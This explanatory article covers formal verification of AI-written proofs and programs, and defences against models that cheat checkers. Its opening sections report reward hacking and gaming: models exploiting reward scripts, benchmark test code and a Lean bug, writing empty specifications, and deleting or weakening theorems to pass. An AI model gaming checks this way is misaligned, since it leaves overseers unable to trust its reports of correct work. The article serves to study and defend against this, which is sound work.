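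A model in training can also exploit the script that runs the checker and calculates the reward, which is often weaker than the checker itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a script that accepts printed output as evidence of a correct program. The paper recommends attacking the script with automatically generated inputs before training begins, instead of looking for cheating afterwards.

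Zhang and colleagues cite GPU programs that exploited the testing code of the KernelBench benchmark and appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than they should. Excluding the affected tasks cut one reported average speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x. In 2025, a version of the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to exploit a bug in how Lean reported errors, writing proofs that only seemed to pass.

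A model that writes its own specification can also write one that guarantees nothing useful. In Dafny, "requires" gives the conditions that must hold before a piece of code runs, and "ensures" gives those that will hold afterwards. Any code that terminates safely satisfies "ensures true", and "requires false" limits the guarantee to situations that never arise. *SpecRL* (2026) gives these empty specifications no reward. Otherwise, an empty specification that passes would score higher than a useful one whose proof nearly works, and the model would learn to write empty ones. *SpecRL* also gives no reward to candidates that change the program or assume the conclusion.

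*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives a model partial credit based on the share of necessary facts it has proved. This helps the model learn but creates another opportunity to cheat. A model that proves eight facts out of ten could raise its score from 80% to 100% by deleting the other two. A separate audit therefore rejects any candidate that alters the specification, regardless of the verifier's result, and the reward also includes hidden facts that the model has to prove. This training raised the success rate on the DafnyBench benchmark from 66.1% to 93.5% and worked better than training with a simple pass-or-fail reward.

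Different defences stop different kinds of cheating:

| Defence | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the statement | Proving something weaker | The condition that Claude removed from the compiler theorem |
| Fix the program | Changing the code to make the proof easier | The agent's change to xv6 |
| Check the list of axioms | Assuming what should be proved | The agent's extra axiom for xv6, or Trail of Bits' use of compiled evaluation |
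| Isolate the generator's code | Tampering with the checker or the reward | A Lean tactic that adds an unchecked theorem |
| Use several checkers | Exploiting a bug in one of them | The Lean bugs that nanoda caught |

If a model is rewarded only when every checker accepts its proof, training also favours exploits that work against all the checkers. Developers can avoid this by keeping one independent checker out of training and using it only on the finished model's proofs.

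Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether defences like these will be enough. One wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it publicly, but nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by models. The one who expects such a proof to appear argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that reviewers will miss some of the exploits.

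The other, who works on Lean tools, argues that a proof that passes comparator must also exist as exported text, which cannot run code. Experts can examine that text safely in many ways, and an exploit that survives one test often fails another. The Collatz "disproof", for instance, would have failed as ordinary Lean source.

This is a good reason to expect experts to expose a false proof of a famous conjecture quickly. There is less reason to expect them to catch a false proof about software, where a project can produce 180 million lines of proof that nobody reads.

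## What a valid proof does not establish

If a checker with no bugs accepts a proof, the recipient knows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. They still have to find out whether the statement means what they want and whether it describes the program that will run.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is a formal question, which a machine can answer by checking the derivation. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about whether a formal statement matches an informal idea, which no machine can answer because the idea itself is not formal.

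To understand a theorem, a reader needs only its statement, any remaining assumptions, and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The reader can skip lemmas and definitions that occur only in the proof, because the checker verifies that the proof uses them correctly.

### A specification for sorting

A sorting program takes a list of whole numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. Let f(L) be the program's output for the list L. A first attempt at a specification might be:

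For every list L, f(L) is in order.

A specification might require only that a program return a list in order, meaning that no item is larger than the item after it. A useless program that always returns the empty list would satisfy this specification.

We could also require f(L) to have the same length as L, but then a program that returns only zeros would pass. We could add that both lists must contain the same values. That still lets the program turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2, which is in order, has three items and contains the values 1 and 2. What we need is for f(L) to be a permutation of L, so that every number occurs equally often in both:

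For every list L, f(L) is in order, and every number x occurs as often in f(L) as in L.

Only the list 1, 2, 2 meets this specification for the input 2, 1, 2. Every input has exactly one correct output, because the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. Any two programs that satisfy the specification therefore return the same results.

If the program sorts customers by age, the result is no longer unique, because two customers of the same age can appear in either order. Users who want such customers to stay in their original order have to specify that.

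The specification also covers only what the program returns. It sets no limit on time or memory and doesn't stop the program from sending a copy of the list to someone else. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes the same gap in a verified proof checker built by AI agents. The checker's theorem guarantees that any proof the checker accepts is correct, but a version that copied its input to a hidden channel, or rejected valid proofs after a secret signal, would still satisfy the theorem.

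### Misleading definitions and impossible assumptions

A statement can look right and still depend on a wrong definition. Suppose a file requires f(L) to be a permutation of L, but defines "A is a permutation of B" to mean that every item of A occurs in B. The empty list has no items, so it counts as a permutation of every list, and the useless program that always returns the empty list passes again. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses small Lean files to show that misleading definitions get past both Lean's proof kernel and nanoda, and that only a person who reads the definitions will notice them.

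Checking that a formal statement is correct can take a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and according to Xena, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. That is reasonable for a famous theorem, but a proof is much weaker evidence that a program's specification is correct, since the specification may be provable only because it is too weak.

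An impossible assumption has the same effect as a bad definition. Suppose a sorting program lets the user supply a comparison, written x ≺ y, and its theorem assumes that for all x and y, exactly one of x ≺ y and y ≺ x is true. When x and y are the same item, the two statements are identical, so they are either both true or both false. No comparison of numbers meets the assumption, so the theorem holds for every program, including one that always returns the empty list. The assumption doesn't appear in Lean's list of axioms because it is part of the theorem's statement.

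Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a course in Hanoi, describe theorems with a hypothesis for which nobody had supplied an example as "sound but possibly vacuous". The best safeguard is to prove that an example exists. Here, the correct assumption is that exactly one of x ≺ y, x = y and y ≺ x is true, and the ordinary "less than" relation on whole numbers satisfies it.

### When the screen shows a different theorem

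People read formulas as text, while the proof kernel works with data structures. A printer turns these structures into text, and a parser does the reverse. Pollack warns that people discussing LCF-style provers often treat the proof kernel as the only critical part and overlook the printer and parser.

Freek Wiedijk later named a test after Pollack. As Kubota explains on the Isabelle mailing list, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. In symbols, every formula φ must satisfy

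parse(print(φ)) = φ.

HOL Light fails this test on Adams's theorem about the oddly named variable, because it reads the printed text back as a different statement.

A system can correctly read back every formula it prints and still mislead users about what it has proved. In his reply to Kubota, Adams imagined a printer that swaps "true" and "false", with a parser that makes the same swap. Users would see the opposite of what the system had proved. Adams calls the missing property faithfulness.

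With a tool like comparator, the recipient writes the statement and doesn't have to rely on how the submitter's system displays it. The recipient still relies on the parser and on any notation their own file imports.

### Buzzard's questions, applied to a program

In November 2026 Buzzard published four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially an AI-generated one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four. For a sorting program from a language model, they could work like this:

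1. **Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** The recipient looks for the permutation requirement, reads the definitions behind it and checks that the assumptions are possible.
2. **Does the code compile?** The recipient compiles it in a sandbox.
3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** The recipient runs comparator with their own copy of the statement, and checks which axioms the theorem uses.
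4. **Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official proof kernel?** The recipient runs other checkers on the exported proof.

A fifth question, which matters for programs but rarely arises in mathematics, is whether the f in the theorem is the program that will run. If someone rewrites the Lean function in C to make it faster, the theorem does not apply to the C version unless there is also a proof that the two are equivalent.

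The answer to Buzzard's first question is often disappointing. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

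Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, asked the four questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The models audited their own work, so they may have missed some errors.

The audit also found that the output of Lean's "lake check" command can be misleading, because it lists the axioms used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's own basic library. To find out which axioms one theorem uses, the recipient has to query that theorem by name in Lean.

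A formal statement can match a written one even when their proofs differ. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) specifies that the result covers the three-dimensional equations with an external force. Bastounis and colleagues dispute whether OpenAI's Lean proof matches its written one. For example, a bound in the written proof needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

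### From the theorem to the running program

A theorem about a program also depends on a description of everything around the program, such as the operating system, the network and the processor. This makes three kinds of fault possible:

- **The specification is wrong or incomplete.** The theorem leaves out something the user needs.
- **The model of the environment is wrong.** The theorem would be useful if, say, the network never lost a message, but real networks do.
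- **The runtime or hardware is faulty.** The model describes correctly what a component should do, but the component does something else.

*Pre-QED* (2026) makes a similar division for a project that turns existing fuzz tests into theorems about compiled libraries. People have to trust the test and the theorem statements, and separately the model of the RISC-V processor and Linux. Another program might call the library in ways the test never does.

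The proofs in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) establish that the cryptographic code computes the right results, but not that it takes the same time whatever the secret key is. If the time varies with the key, an attacker could use it to work out the key. The proofs also rely on descriptions of special processor instructions that people carefully copied from the manufacturers' documents.

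Mistakes can also enter where a verified program reads its input or reports its result. Philipp's team of AI agents tested a solver called Sundance, which produces proofs that a set of conditions is contradictory. In the solver's input language, users can add conditions temporarily:

1. Assume p.
2. Temporarily assume "not p".
3. Remove the temporary assumption.
4. Ask whether the remaining assumptions are contradictory.

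The correct answer is no, because only p remains. Sundance ignored the instruction to remove an assumption, so for input like this it would answer yes and supply a valid proof that p and "not p" contradict each other. A verified checker accepted such a proof because it was valid, though for a different problem from the one Sundance was given. Necula and Lee's protocol prevents this by having the host compute the formula itself.

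The agents deliberately altered a verified checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered program still passed verification because the theorem did not yet cover the printed message. The agents then extended the theorem to require a valid proof before the program calls the function that prints "verified".

### Bugs in verified software

Lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that for any data under 1 gigabyte, compressing it and then decompressing it returns the original:

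decompress(compress(data)) = data.

By itself, this is a weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Lean-zip's other proofs cover details of the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes how a Claude agent searched for bugs in lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code 105,823,818 times. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

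One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n, because each array has a 24-byte header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around:

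24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime therefore allocated 23 bytes, while the program treated the buffer as having room for almost 2⁶⁴ and could write far past its end. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then. An attacker could trigger both bugs through the same number in the ZIP file, so a specification that required lean-zip to check that number would have protected against both.

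The theorem about lean-zip's compression does not cover memory safety. Much of the credit for the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code probably belongs to the Lean language, which prevents most such errors even in programs without proofs.

In an older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the layer that connects verified code to the network and disk, two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. They also searched the verified protocols, which are hard to implement, for more than eight months and found no mistakes.

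| System | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice | Specification |
| Chapar | A test meant to detect outdated data checked a condition that was always true | Specification |
| Chapar | The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the real one could lose or repeat messages | Model of the environment |
| Verdi | Verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind | Model of the environment, which ignored memory limits |
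| Verdi | Unverified code expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it did not | Runtime |

IronFleet's program handled repeated requests correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues could disable this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and their definition of correctness did not include this property. Users who assumed it did could still have built faulty applications on a verified server.

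Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware, which partly explains why they found none there. The more recent *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examines bounded model checking, which tests all of a program's behaviours up to a fixed limit. It reports specification errors in 35 test programs across ten of the 24 open-source projects studied.

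### A shorter list of things to check

Defenders of verification reply that every program depends on assumptions, and that a proof makes them explicit. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish theirs in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, for the ARM version, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in the right initial state.
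- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Instructions that manage the processor's caches don't affect how the kernel behaves.
- Other devices, such as disk or network hardware, do not overwrite the kernel's memory.

On some processors, seL4's users don't have to trust the compiler, because a tool checks the compiled code against the C code. The proof of seL4's confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing.

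This reply is convincing if the list is complete and somebody checks it. A reviewer can study 340 lines of assembly far more thoroughly than a whole operating system. The bugs in the 2017 study were also in small interface components, of only a few hundred lines each, and a testing tool aimed at these components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But a proof doesn't always reveal a missing assumption. seL4's developers admit that, for one part of their treatment of virtual memory, users have to trust that the developers identified all the necessary conditions.

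### Checking the specification

The simplest precaution is to keep the theorem statement short and base it on definitions that many people already use. For example, a sorting theorem can use a standard library's definition of "permutation" instead of a new one. A short statement is not always possible, and even the Princeton checker for proof-carrying code needed more lines of specification than of program.

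Developers can also test the specification itself. For the input [2, 1, 2], a specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 2] and reject [], [1, 2] and [1, 1, 2]. These four cases expose every faulty version above that concerns the output. For a complicated format, existing software can provide the examples. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, and tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files. Philipp's agents found errors in the published standard for solver input, including a misplaced parenthesis in a definition.

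Another test is to break the program on purpose and see whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably leaves something out. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code. For three functions in IronFleet, it needed an average of 18, 377, and 8,015 attempts to find a change that let repeated requests through but still passed verification. They also confirmed the gap by proving from the specification alone that a single request could change a counter to any value.

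Fonseca and colleagues recommend that a specification's tests be designed by people who did not write it. In Philipp's project, separate AI agents look for counterexamples to each specification, and every counterexample becomes a permanent test. A person then decides whether the specification matches what was intended. The system blocks the agents that write the program from changing the specification, so any mistake the reviewers missed also stays in place. All the agents use models from one family, so they may miss the same mistakes, and Philipp suggests using a second family for some of the work.
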